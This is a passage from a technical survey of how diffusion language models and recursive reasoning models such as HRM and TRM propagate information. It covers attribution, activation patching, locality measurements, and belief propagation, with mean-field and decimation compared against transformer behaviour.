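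These results count against using attention to choose a decoding order. They are less relevant to DAPD, which uses attention to avoid decoding dependent tokens in the same step, because Berrayana and colleagues ran every method one token at a time.

They also propose a measure of readiness that doesn't use attention. For a masked position v, they reveal the correct token at another masked position u and calculate

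Δ(v ← u) = KL( p(xᵥ | visible, correct xᵤ) ‖ p(xᵥ | visible) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Pre-Commit score μ(v) is the largest value of Δ over all u. A high score means that v's belief is still sensitive to something the model has not filled in.

The margin m(v) is the gap between the two highest probabilities at v. Berrayana and colleagues prove that if m(v) > √(2μ(v)), no single correct reveal can change the top prediction. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of μ can move any probability by at most √(μ/2). In the worst case, the leading token loses this much and a rival gains as much, so the gap shrinks by at most √(2μ). If the top probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, the margin is 0.5 and the guarantee holds when μ is below 0.125.

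They applied the test to every token that Dream committed on 100 Sudokus:

| Order of filling in | Guaranteed stable | Stable, but not guaranteed | Changed by a single reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin first | 62.9% (76.8% correct) | 13.3% (56.9% correct) | 23.9% (7.5% correct) |
| Left to right, same as DOS | 47.4% (73.1% correct) | 12.1% (70.4% correct) | 40.5% (20.7% correct) |

The simple margin rule already waits for dependencies more often than DOS does. But nearly a quarter of the guaranteed tokens were still wrong under the margin rule, possibly because correcting them would take several reveals.

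The Pre-Commit score requires the right answer, so a sampler can't use it, but an analyst with a solved puzzle can. To explain a mistake, the analyst should instead reveal the token the model actually wrote at u, because that is the token the other positions read.

### Token attribution at each step

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, do this separately for each layer and refinement step. Let a be the activations at one layer with the prompt present, and a′ the activations with the prompt masked and the generated tokens unchanged. Let F be the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer at that step. The attribution, called DLIG, is

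DLIG = (a − a′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a)(a′ + r(a − a′)) dr,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient along a straight line between the two states. Adding up the entries at each position gives that position's score, and the scores over all positions sum to F with the prompt minus F without it.

Aswal and Hudelot tried DLIG on a 355-million-parameter model that answered questions by following a chain of facts, such as "every yerpus is a zumpus". Support for the correct option was concentrated on the facts in the right chain, especially in later layers and early steps. But the concentration was nearly the same for 286 correct answers and 69 wrong ones. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that, in its failures, the model finds the right facts and then uses them wrongly. The method may instead fail to detect whatever separates success from failure. They describe the results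 as hypotheses for causal tests to confirm.

At a late step, the DLIG score also leaves out anything the prompt contributed through tokens written earlier, because those tokens stay in place when the prompt is removed. And F covers the whole answer, so an analyst would have to restrict it to a particular position's token to draw edges to that position.

### Jacobians and activation patching

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. For an earlier state at position v and a later state at position u, the strength of influence is

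Kᵤᵥ = ‖∂zᵤ/∂zᵥ‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This gives an entry for every pair of positions. It suits recursive models, whose states are continuous, better than diffusion models, where sampling a token interrupts the derivative. It describes only very small changes. (The same derivatives help to show whether repeated updates settle down.)

Activation patching makes larger changes. In the usual form, described in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one, then copies a single activation from the clean run into the corrupted run:

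hᵥ(corrupted) ← hᵥ(clean).

If p is the probability of the correct answer, the share of the damage that this repairs is

(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) corrupts a masked diffusion model's input with mask symbols instead of the random noise used on autoregressive models, because the diffusion model was trained on masked input. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced how four models recall facts. Patching had the most effect at the last token of the subject's name in the early to middle layers and at the answer position in the upper layers.

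*TimeROME-DLM* (2026) patches a state in LLaDA at one refinement step and measures the answer's log-probability at later steps. The effect was strongest around steps 1 and 2 of 8, but this is an average over only eight facts.

These three studies measure the effect of one location on an answer. Building an influence graph also requires measuring that location's effect on every other position.

### Interaction locality in HRM and TRM

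In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) measured those effects in released versions of HRM and TRM to find out whether influence stays close to where it starts. If HRM's high-level state does the planning, as HRM's designers suggest, its influence should reach the furthest.

They added random noise to the state at one position v, ran the model on, and compared every position's state with its value in an undisturbed run:

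Aᵤᵥ = ‖zᵤ(disturbed) − zᵤ(clean)‖.

The locality ratio is the share of the total change that falls in a neighbourhood N(v):

L(v) = Σ_{u in N(v)} Aᵤᵥ / Σᵤ Aᵤᵥ.

In mazes, the neighbourhood was every cell within one move along the path. In Sudoku it was the 3 × 3 box, and in the ARC-AGI grid puzzles it was the connected object of the same colour. The baseline is the ratio expected if the change fell at random on neighbourhoods of the same size.

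The noise has to be strong enough to have an effect. For mazes and Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura aimed to lower the disturbed position's own accuracy by roughly 30%. For ARC-AGI, they made the noise as strong as the signal. They set these levels without reference to the locality ratio, so they could not have tuned the noise to get a local result.

| Model and task | Examples | Locality within the high-level state | Baseline |
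|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | 50 | 0.373 | 0.026 |
| HRM, Sudoku | 30 | 0.374 | 0.111 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI | 30 | 0.619 | 0.384 |
| TRM, mazes | 50 | 0.580 | 0.026 |
| TRM, Sudoku | 30 | 0.193 | 0.111 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI | 30 | 0.754 | 0.314 |

The high-level state was more local than chance in all six cases, and at least as local as the low-level state. In TRM on mazes, the low-level state scored only 0.032. These results contradict the simple account that the high-level state works globally and the low-level state locally. From one cycle to the next, though, TRM's high-level ratio on mazes was only 0.039. Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that positions write local summaries, which later cycles spread.

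The ratio partly measures how much a position affects itself, because each neighbourhood includes the disturbed position. The Sudoku baseline of 0.111, for instance, is 9 cells out of 81, including the disturbed one. A position that mostly changed its own later state and sent almost nothing to its neighbours would therefore score high. When Miyanishi and Morimura left the disturbed cell out of a breakdown of the Sudoku results, cells in the same box, row or column received about as much change as expected by chance. Most of the apparent locality in Sudoku may therefore come from cells affecting themselves. Leaving the disturbed position v out of both sums would measure message passing better.

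The Jacobian results conflicted with the patching results. In HRM's low-level state, about 25% of the Jacobian influence between different Sudoku cells was between cells in the same column but different boxes, compared with 7.5% expected by chance. Miyanishi and Morimura infer that the Sudoku structure is a collective property of the representation that individual disturbances don't reveal.

A simpler explanation is that noise strong enough to remove 30% of a cell's accuracy may be too large for patching and Jacobians to agree. For very small random noise, the average squared change at u is proportional to K²ᵤᵥ, so the two methods should give nearly the same map if they start and end at the same points. Repeating the patching with progressively weaker noise would show whether the column pattern appears.

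The same study includes a clear case of local attention without local causal effects in MTU3D, a model that locates objects in three-dimensional scenes. On 30 indoor scenes, Miyanishi and Morimura disturbed the features of one object as they entered the model's main encoder. Nearby objects received 0.479 of the change, against a baseline of 0.359. Inside the encoder, attention and Jacobians were still concentrated on nearby objects in all four layers. But when the researchers restored activations there, the recovery was no more local than chance, so an attention map would have been misleading about the causal effects.

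### How an influence map can mislead

Patching measures total influence, including influence that passes through other positions. In the three-digit sum, disturbing b eventually changes a, though neither position attends to the other. An analyst can test for a direct edge by holding c at its clean value while disturbing b, or by reading the state at a after a single attention layer, before information from b can reach it through c.

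Indirect paths also matter for dependency graphs. DAPD can fill in two positions in the same step if no edge joins them, even when both have an edge to a third position that is still masked. For example, if three words in a row each usually agree with their neighbours, the first and third depend on each other until the model fills in the second. Kim and colleagues consider such cases negligible in natural language, but they may not be negligible in puzzles.

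A weak influence can look widespread because dividing by the total change hides how large that total was. A disturbance that causes faint changes everywhere gets the same ratio as one that causes strong changes everywhere. Any claim that a state communicates globally therefore also needs a check of how much the disturbance lowered accuracy at its own position. Miyanishi and Morimura report this drop and treat a value below 0.1 as a sign of dilution.

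The graph can also change from step to step. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that sinks in LLaDA and Dream often stay in place for a few steps and then move or vanish. For image models, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies sinks separately for each attention head and step before suppressing them. Each edge needs a time as well as a direction, because averaging over steps loses the order of events. If c influences b at step 1 and a influences c at step 2, the average shows a path from a to b that no message could have travelled.

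The choice of neighbourhood can decide the result. Miyanishi and Morimura fixed theirs before measuring, so they could not pick whichever scored best. But a Sudoku cell's box contains only 8 of the 20 cells that constrain it, so a message from a cell in the same row but outside the box counts as non-local, even though the rules link the two cells directly. An analyst who tries several neighbourhoods should choose one using one set of puzzles and report the ratio on another, alongside ratios for random groupings of the same size. A mistake here carries over into any update rule the analyst infers, because the neighbourhood determines which inputs the rule may use.

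## Belief propagation and the proofs that transformers can perform it

An analyst who has a state and an influence graph can ask whether the network's updates match a known algorithm. Belief propagation (BP) is an obvious first candidate because, like the network, it holds a belief at every position and revises all of them over several rounds. Some papers claim to prove that transformers already perform BP. To judge those claims, we need BP's exact rules, since small changes to them give a different algorithm.

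### Factor graphs and the sum-product equations

BP applies when a joint distribution splits into local pieces:

p(x) = (1/Z) Πₐ fₐ(xₐ).

Each factor fₐ is a non-negative function of a few variables xₐ, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In Sudoku, each cell is a variable, and each row, column and box has a factor that equals 1 if its cells all differ and 0 otherwise. A factor graph has a node for every variable, a node for every factor, and an edge between each factor and every variable it depends on.

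To find the distribution of one variable, we could add up the probabilities of all complete assignments, but their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. BP sends messages along the edges instead. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, give the rules as

n_{i→a}(xᵢ) = Π_{c≠a} m_{c→i}(xᵢ)

m_{a→i}(xᵢ) = Σ fₐ(xₐ) Π_{j≠i} n_{j→a}(xⱼ).

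The first line is the message from variable i to factor a, a product over the other factors c attached to i. The second is the message from factor a to variable i. It sums over the values of the factor's other variables j. The belief at i is the product of all its incoming messages, scaled to sum to 1:

bᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ Πₐ m_{a→i}(xᵢ).

Both products exclude the node receiving the message, so no node sends a neighbour's information straight back to it. Much of the argument about transformers depends on this exclusion.

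Suppose three positions form a chain, and each can be "yes" or "no". The factor between neighbours is 3 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Evidence at position 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The message from position 1 to position 2 gives "yes" a weight of 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.8 and "no" a weight of 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2. Scaling these weights to sum to 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The same calculation turns 0.7 into 0.6 at position 3. Messages in the other direction change nothing, because positions 2 and 3 have no evidence of their own and each message leaves out whatever came from its recipient. The beliefs in "yes" are therefore 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, all exact.

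BP is exact on every tree, meaning a graph without loops. Cutting any edge of a tree splits it into two parts that share no variables, and the message across that edge summarizes everything in the part it comes from. Messages that meet at a node therefore carry separate evidence, so multiplying them is correct.

### Double counting in a loop

A third factor now joins position 3 to position 1, again weighting agreement 3 to 1. Positions 2 and 3 still have no evidence of their own, so the exact belief at position 1 stays at 0.9. If position 1 is "yes", the four joint settings of positions 2 and 3 have weights of 27, 3, 3 and 3, and position 2 is "yes" in 30/36 of the total. If position 1 is "no", that share is 6/36. The exact belief at position 2 is therefore 0.9 × 30/36 + 0.1 × 6/36 = 0.767, and position 3 has the same value by symmetry.

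BP gets a different answer:

1. Position 1 sends 0.7 to both neighbours.
2. Positions 2 and 3 pass this on to each other, weakened to 0.6. Position 2 now multiplies odds of 7:3 from position 1 by odds of 3:2 from position 3 and reaches 0.778. Both messages come from the same piece of evidence, but BP treats them as independent.
3. Positions 2 and 3 each send 0.55 to position 1. The exclusion rule doesn't stop them, because position 3 received this information from position 2 and not from position 1. Position 1 multiplies its original odds of 9:1 by 11:9 twice, which raises its belief to 0.931.
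4. Position 1 sends out slightly stronger messages, about 0.708 instead of 0.7, and the cycle repeats.

The beliefs settle at about 0.932 for position 1 and 0.788 for the other two. Position 1's own evidence has made its belief more confident.

### What a fixed point means on a graph with loops

The settled values do solve a problem, though not the original one. For a trial distribution b, define the free energy

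F(b) = −Σₓ b(x) ln Πₐ fₐ(xₐ) + Σₓ b(x) ln b(x).

This equals −ln Z + KL(b ‖ p), so its minimum is at b = p. But b assigns a number to every complete assignment, which is far too many to store. The Bethe free energy keeps only a belief bᵢ for each variable and a joint belief bₐ for the variables in each factor:

F_Bethe = Σₐ Σ bₐ(xₐ) ln[bₐ(xₐ)/fₐ(xₐ)] − Σᵢ (dᵢ − 1) Σ bᵢ(xᵢ) ln bᵢ(xᵢ),

where dᵢ is the number of factors attached to variable i. The second sum corrects for variables that appear in several factors. On a tree, the formula is exact.

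Yedidia and colleagues prove that the fixed points of BP with positive beliefs are the stationary points of the Bethe free energy inside the set of beliefs that sum to 1 and agree with each other where they overlap. At a stationary point the gradient is zero in every allowed direction, so it can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. If no factor is ever zero, at least one fixed point exists. BP may still fail to reach it, because the updates do not reduce the Bethe free energy at every round. (Whether repeated updates settle depends on contraction, and damping can help.)

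The triangle above has a single loop and no zero factors. Belief propagation has a unique fixed point on such graphs, so running more rounds or changing the starting point would not correct the 0.932.

Some BP fixed points don't correspond to any joint distribution. In another of their examples, the factors favor agreement by 4 to 1 between positions 1 and 2 and between positions 1 and 3, but favor disagreement by 4 to 1 between positions 2 and 3. BP has a stable fixed point at which each favored outcome has probability 0.8. In a joint distribution where position 1 agrees with each of the others with probability 0.8, positions 2 and 3 would differ with probability at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, because they can differ only if at least one of them differs from position 1.

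BP can also produce a preference without evidence. In a graph of four binary positions, all connected to each other and with no evidence, the exact beliefs are 0.5 however strong the coupling is. BP also gives 0.5 when the coupling favours equal values over unequal ones by less than 3 to 1. Above that ratio, the uniform fixed point becomes unstable and two stable ones appear, one favouring each value. A model that behaved like BP could therefore reach a confident answer that its input does not support.

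Sudoku is a further complication because its factors can take the value zero. Yedidia and colleagues expect a similar correspondence to hold there, but they say their argument is not fully rigorous.

### Coppola's theorems

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes the broadest claim about transformers. The paper considers networks whose feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Its inverse is the log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Attention collects two messages m₀ and m₁, each a probability, and the feed-forward layer combines them as

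σ(w₀·logit(m₀) + w₁·logit(m₁) + b).

With w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, this multiplies the odds, which is how BP combines messages about a binary variable. For example, messages of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.73.

The paper presents its main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs:

- **Any weights.** Every sigmoid transformer performs weighted BP on an implicit factor graph, one round per layer. The positions are the variables, the attention weights define the edges, and the feed-forward weights define the factors.
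- **Constructed weights.** Particular weights perform exact BP on a graph described in the input. Each token lists a node's belief, its factor table, its own index and a neighbour's index, and two attention heads look up the beliefs of two neighbours. Factors with k variables split into pairs, which multiplies the number of layers by ⌈log₂ k⌉.
- **Uniqueness.** If a sigmoid transformer produces exact posteriors for all inputs on such a graph, its weights must be the BP weights.

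The any-weights theorem doesn't show what a trained model has learned, because it holds equally for a network with random weights, one trained on Sudoku, and one trained on Sudoku with scrambled answers. Coppola describes the proof as "definitional", since the implicit graph is built so that BP on it is the same computation as the transformer's. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions describe the networks people use.

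Coppola anticipates the objection that the result is trivial and replies that identifying the transformer with BP is informative because nobody designed it as BP, yet attention matches BP's step of gathering messages and the feed-forward layer matches its update. This would be a good reply if the match were close, but the two differ in several places.

A standard feed-forward layer does not take the log-odds of its inputs. With sigmoid activations, it computes a weighted sum of finitely many sigmoids before the output function. That sum is bounded, but log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, so a standard layer that reads probabilities can't perform the belief propagation update exactly for all inputs. Instead of sigmoids, most transformers use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smooth variant of it.

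Multiplying the log-odds by a fixed weight does not reproduce an ordinary factor. The 3-to-1 factor in the chain turned 0.9 into 0.7, which requires a weight of 0.39, and then turned 0.7 into 0.6, which requires 0.48. A message through this factor cannot exceed 0.75, however strong the sender's belief, but a weighted log-odds term has no such ceiling. Coppola's gathering step also copies each neighbour's whole belief without removing what the receiver contributed to it. This is harmless when information flows only from premises to conclusions, but on a chain where messages pass in both directions, it would return evidence to its source.

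A transformer's attention weights depend on the input and differ between layers, so the implicit graph changes as the computation proceeds. Belief propagation is exact on a tree only after enough rounds on the same tree. A recursive model comes closer to using a fixed graph because it reuses its parameters, but its attention pattern can still change whenever its state does.

### How far the uniqueness theorem reaches

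The uniqueness theorem is the better reply to the objection about random weights, because random weights don't satisfy it. It also appears to let an analyst infer a network's internal mechanism from its outputs, which is what analysts most want to do.

For the feed-forward weights, the argument is short. Write u and v for the two log-odds. The sigmoid never gives the same output for two different inputs, so

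σ(w₀u + w₁v + b) = σ(u + v)

requires w₀u + w₁v + b = u + v. Setting u = v = 0 gives b = 0, and varying u and v separately gives w₀ = w₁ = 1. But this assumes that the layer already receives the log-odds of the right two messages and combines them in this form. It rules out other weights within the form, and leaves open whether a network computes the answer in some other way.

The theorem also requires exact posteriors on every input, whereas trained networks only approximate them. The theorem does not establish that a network with nearly exact outputs has weights close to those of BP. In Coppola's own experiment, a standard ReLU transformer with about 5,000 parameters was trained on 18,000 random factor graphs and matched the exact posteriors on 2,000 others with an average error of 0.00075. Coppola accepts that such a network has found some way to produce the right outputs, and that its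 internal quantities need not be those of BP.

The task was also very easy. Each graph had two binary variables and one factor, with no other evidence. The exact posteriors are the row and column sums of a 2 × 2 table, divided by the total. A network can compute them without passing a belief from one variable to the other, and the graph has no loop through which evidence could return to the variable it came from.

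A second experiment tested BP itself, without a transformer, on 500 random graphs with one or two loops. BP converged on all of them, and the average error was at most 0.0036. The factor values were random numbers between 0.1 and 1, which often couple the variables only weakly. The average error on Coppola's triangles was 0.002, compared with 0.032 at position 1 of the triangle above.

The premise is hard to state for a language model because nobody has specified the graph on which its posteriors should be exact. Sudoku has a specified graph, but its cells take nine values and its constraints form many loops. Plain BP is only approximate on such graphs, so exact posteriors there would not be evidence of plain BP.

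Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, offers another formal proof of exact Bayesian inference, which holds if the network's updates satisfy a Bayes condition on the joint distribution. Experiments have to settle whether a given trained network meets this condition. For example, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found evidence that transformers trained on tree-generated data can implement BP.

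### Attention from max-product belief propagation

Another approach is to derive the attention formula from BP instead of fitting a graph to it. Fu (2026), in *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, starts from max-product BP, which replaces the sum in a factor's message with a maximum. It looks for the most probable joint assignment, whereas sum-product BP looks for the distribution of each variable. Fu treats the value at each position as a continuous vector z and proceeds as follows:

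1. Take logarithms, so that the log belief at position i is a sum of log messages.
2. Store only the value zᵢ at which this sum is largest.
3. Approximate each log message by a parabola around its own peak. For the message from j to i, call the peak ẑⱼᵢ and the curvature Hⱼᵢ. This is a second-order Taylor expansion.
4. Find the peak of the summed parabolas, which is the average of the separate peaks weighted by curvature: zᵢ = Σⱼ Hⱼᵢẑⱼᵢ / Σⱼ Hⱼᵢ.
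5. Assume that each message curves equally in all directions, so that Hⱼᵢ becomes a single number. Set this number to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), where q and k are the query and key vectors, and set the peak ẑⱼᵢ to the value vector vⱼ.

The result is softmax attention. A sharply peaked message counts for more, so attention weights would measure how precise each message is. For example, if two messages peak at 2 and 6 with curvatures of 3 and 1, the combined peak is (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3.

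Steps 1 to 4 explain why a weighted average might appear. Step 5 then sets the curvature equal to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) by assumption, since nothing in BP makes them equal. Step 5 also drops BP's exclusion rule, under which the message from j to i depends on the factor between them and on everything j has received except from i. In attention, vⱼ depends only on the state at j, including whatever i contributed to it, and every receiver gets the same vector.

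The parabola is a poor approximation for many discrete problems. A message that allows a Sudoku cell to be either 3 or 7 has two peaks, and averaging can give a value between them. Fu also assumes that pairwise factors can approximate larger ones. Sudoku's rules split exactly into pairs of cells that must differ, but the constraint on the three-digit sum modulo 3 can't be split into pairs because it restricts the three digits only jointly.

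Fu also treats the change of weights from one layer to the next as a step of expectation–maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden variables and re-estimating a model's parameters. But training fixes those weights before the input arrives, so they can't be estimated from that input. The idea fits refinement loops even less well, because they run the same network at every step.

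In an experiment on attention, Fu clusters the final vectors of four text models and finds that compound words group together. Many other accounts would also predict this. Fu leaves quantitative tests, such as comparing attention maps with known dependency graphs, to future work. Kim and colleagues' chained sums are a partial test of this kind for masked diffusion models.

### Mean-field updates and plain attention

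An older algorithm works without the exclusion rule. Mean-field inference approximates p by a product of independent beliefs and chooses the beliefs that minimise the free energy. With pairwise factors, the update is

bᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ fᵢ(xᵢ) exp( Σⱼ Σ bⱼ(xⱼ) ln fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ),

where fᵢ is the evidence at i and the inner sum is over the values of xⱼ. Position j contributes its whole belief to every neighbour. It also averages the logarithm of the factor, where BP averages the factor itself.

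On the three-position chain, position 1 starts at 0.9 and moves position 2 to 0.707. Position 2 then sends this belief back, and position 1 rises to 0.934, although no new evidence has arrived. BP avoids this on a chain because position 2 leaves out what it received from position 1. After enough rounds, the beliefs are:

| Graph and method | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
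| Chain, exact and BP | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Chain, mean-field | 0.944 | 0.788 | 0.653 |
| Loop, exact | 0.900 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| Loop, BP | 0.932 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Loop, mean-field | 0.978 | 0.864 | 0.864 |

The chain's 0.788 matches the loop's value only by chance. BP double-counts evidence that travels around a loop, while mean-field also double-counts evidence across a single edge.

Plain attention is closer to mean-field inference than to belief propagation. Within one attention head, each position sends the same value vector to all receivers, whereas belief propagation requires a separate message for each direction of each edge.

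*Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) makes the resemblance precise with a probabilistic model of a sentence in which every word has a hidden label and a "head", the word it depends on grammatically. Mean-field inference alternates between two updates. The first makes the probability that word j is the head of word i proportional to the exponential of the expected compatibility of their labels under current beliefs. This has the form exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), as in attention, but is derived from the inference instead of assumed. The second updates the beliefs about each word's label by summing the beliefs about the other words' labels, weighted by these probabilities.

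If compatibility doesn't depend on which word is the head, the second update contains a term that Wu and Tu call "almost identical" to scaled dot-product attention. The only difference is that a word cannot attend to itself. Their complete model differs more from a transformer. It uses one matrix for both keys and values and another for both queries and outputs, and it has no feed-forward layer. It also repeats the same weights at every iteration and adds the original word scores back in each time. TRM similarly reuses one network and adds the question x at every update of its working state, so a recursive model is in these respects closer to the derivation than an ordinary transformer.

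*Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) deliberately adds one BP step to attention, because standard attention mainly captures direct links between tokens, and reports better results on small language models. The nodes of its graph are rows of the attention matrix, not the model's beliefs about tokens. Evidence can't return to its source in one step, so the exclusion rule makes no difference.

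A whole network could perform BP even though one attention layer resembles mean-field. BP excludes a neighbour's own contribution from the message it sends to that neighbour, which in logarithms means subtracting that contribution from the log belief. A network with several heads and feed-forward layers could store each neighbour's contribution in a separate part of its state and subtract the right one. A problem whose graph is a tree would help to distinguish BP from mean-field, because there BP leaves position 1 at 0.9, while mean-field inflates it to 0.944.

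## Testing trained models against belief propagation

Proofs that a transformer can perform belief propagation (BP) leave open whether a trained one does. To test a trained network, an analyst can take four steps:

1. Choose data for which someone can compute the exact distribution of each hidden token, or at least the best estimate that a local method can reach.
2. Compare the network's full probabilities with BP's, and not just the top predictions. If the exact probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a network that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has the same accuracy, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact answer is 0.31.
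3. Repeat the comparison on kinds of input that were absent from training, where methods that agree on familiar data may come apart.
4. Look inside the network for the quantities BP would compute, then change them and see whether the output follows.

### Sequences grown on a tree

Garnier-Brun and colleagues took the first three steps, and part of the fourth, using artificial sequences of 16 symbols. Each sequence grows from a root symbol that takes one of four values. A fixed table gives the probability Mₐbc that a parent a produces the pair of children (b, c). Each child then produces its own pair by the same table, and the 16 symbols of the fourth generation, the leaves of the tree, form the sequence. Each pair can come from only one parent, so the table and all 16 leaves determine the root. If one leaf is hidden, BP on the tree gives its exact distribution given the other 15.

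The researchers then removed correlations level by level, a method they call hierarchical filtering. At filter level k, they drew the 2ᵏ symbols of generation k independently given the root, keeping each symbol's probability given the root unchanged. Below that generation, the pair table applies as before. With k = 0 the tree is complete, with k = 2 there are four blocks of four leaves linked only through the root, and with k = 4 all the leaves are independent given the root. Each filter level has its own version of BP, BPₖ, which is exact only for data of that level.

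The networks were ordinary transformer encoders with four layers and one attention head per layer. Some learned to predict the root and others to fill in a single masked leaf. Given enough data, both kinds reached the accuracy of the corresponding BP algorithm.

The researchers also trained networks at one filter level and tested them at another. A network trained at level k scored the same as BPₖ, even on data for which BPₖ was no longer the best method. The full probabilities also matched closely, although the networks had been trained only on the symbols that occurred, without their probabilities. On sequences of uniformly random symbols, which differ greatly from the training data, the masked-leaf probabilities still correlated strongly with BP's, though with more scatter.

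Early in training on the complete tree, the model's predictions were closest to those of BP₄, which ignores all correlations except those between each leaf and the root. They then moved towards versions of BP that include more and more of the tree, ending at BP₀.

This is strong evidence about which function the networks compute, and the mismatched tests rule out a network that merely fits the training data. But the tests can't distinguish BP from other ways to calculate the same posterior. BPₖ gives the exact posterior under the training distribution, so any other exact method would give the same numbers on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

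The networks also filled in only one leaf out of 16, in a single pass, whereas a diffusion model starts with every position masked. Testing a diffusion model would require repeating the comparison at many masking ratios.

### What the attention maps and probes establish

For the networks trained on masked leaves, Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged the attention maps over 10,000 sequences. At k = 4 the maps were almost uniform. At lower filter levels, they showed blocks of up to about 2⁴⁻ᵏ positions, the same size as the correlated blocks in the data. With the complete tree, successive layers covered larger and larger blocks, in the same order that BP combines pairs as it moves up the tree.

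They also froze the network trained on the complete tree and trained small networks, called probes, to predict a leaf's ancestors from that leaf's state after each layer. The probes did well on ancestors up to the level matching the layer, and worse on higher ones. Probes trained only on the first and last positions were somewhat less accurate at other positions but showed the same progression. In networks trained on filtered data, probes recovered ancestors accurately only up to the level where the filtering began.

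The structure of the data must have caused the differences in attention patterns across filter levels, because the architecture stayed the same while the data changed. The attention maps and probes are compatible with BP, but neither involves changing a state inside a trained network and measuring the effect on its output. A probe can find information that the network never uses. Similar maps could also come from a different algorithm, since any network that predicts the masked leaf well has to combine information from larger and larger blocks somehow.

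Training a new readout to predict the root from the frozen encoder has the same limitation. Pre-training the encoder greatly reduced the number of labelled examples needed, so information about the root was available to the new readout. This does not show whether the original masked-leaf predictions depended on that information.

The number of layers also complicates the comparison. BP normally passes messages up the tree and then down again, which would take eight layers for a tree of four levels. Garnier-Brun and colleagues construct weights that produce the same result in four. Attention in their construction depends only on position, and each token stores a 4 × 4 table that makes the downward pass unnecessary. The construction needs 28 numbers per token, well within the 128 that the trained networks had. They say it is not an exact explanation of the trained networks. On the root task,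 networks with three layers also did about as well as those with four, so an accurate network does not need a separate layer for each level.

### BP-guided decimation

BP itself can drive a sampler that closely resembles masked diffusion. Much of the research on such samplers uses random 4-SAT problems. Each constraint, or clause, names four true-or-false variables and forbids one of their 16 joint settings. The density α is the number of clauses per variable, and higher densities make problems harder. Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2007), in *Solving Constraint Satisfaction Problems through Belief Propagation-guided decimation*, analysed the following procedure:

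1. Run BP to estimate the distribution of every variable that is still open.
2. Pick an open variable at random.
3. Draw a value from its estimated distribution and fix it.
4. Repeat with the smaller problem that remains, until every variable has a value or a contradiction appears.

If a trained network replaces BP in the first step, the procedure becomes masked diffusion with one token per step. The steps must be repeated because, as Montanari and colleagues point out, running BP once and guessing all the variables together has an exponentially small chance of success, since each guess ignores the others.

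If the distributions in the first step were exact, the procedure would solve every solvable problem, because it would never draw a value with probability zero. By the chain rule of probability, it would also choose every solution equally often. BP's estimates have small errors, which matter most when one decision forces many others. Fixing a variable can leave a clause with only one way to be satisfied, which forces a second variable, which may force a third.

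Let φ(θ) be the fraction of variables that are fixed or forced once the sampler has fixed a fraction θ. The slope dφ/dθ is the average number of variables that each new decision settles. While the slope is finite, the cascades of forced variables stay small and usually cover a part of the factor graph without loops, where no contradiction can arise. If the slope becomes infinite, cascades spread around loops, and two chains of implications can require opposite values for the same variable.

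For 4-SAT, the slope first becomes infinite at α ≈ 8.05, when the sampler has fixed about 35% of the variables. In a test with 4,000 variables, the sampler solved a problem with α = 7, but at α = 8.4 it reached a contradiction at roughly the predicted point in the run. The threshold depends on unproved assumptions, but the simulations support it.

If a masked diffusion model fails in a similar way, committing a single token partway through the run should suddenly make the beliefs at many masked positions nearly certain. An analyst can look for this in a log of beliefs without knowing how the network computes them.

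Zdeborová (2008), in *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems*, reports that the procedure works best in practice when each step takes the variable with the most biased belief and fixes it to its more likely value. This removes as few solutions as possible at each step, but the procedure is no longer meant to sample them evenly. To save time, she also recommends fixing a small fraction of the variables at each step. Masked diffusion samplers similarly commit several tokens at once.

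Zdeborová identifies a second way the sampler can fail, besides cascades. In some problems, only one solution remains possible well before the sampler has fixed every variable, and from then on it can no longer work around an earlier error. For example, if each constraint requires exactly one or three of its five variables to be true, and each variable appears in four constraints, fixing about 73% of the variables according to one solution rules out all the others.

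In *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*, Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023) extended this type of analysis to modern generative models. They treat autoregressive sampling as the recovery of erased variables, and diffusion as the removal of Gaussian noise. They assume that the target distribution is known, so any failure they find comes from the sampling problem, not a shortage of training data. Sampling becomes hard if, over some range of noise levels, an uninformative state remains stable although a better one exists. Efficient denoising methods then get stuck in the uninformative state.

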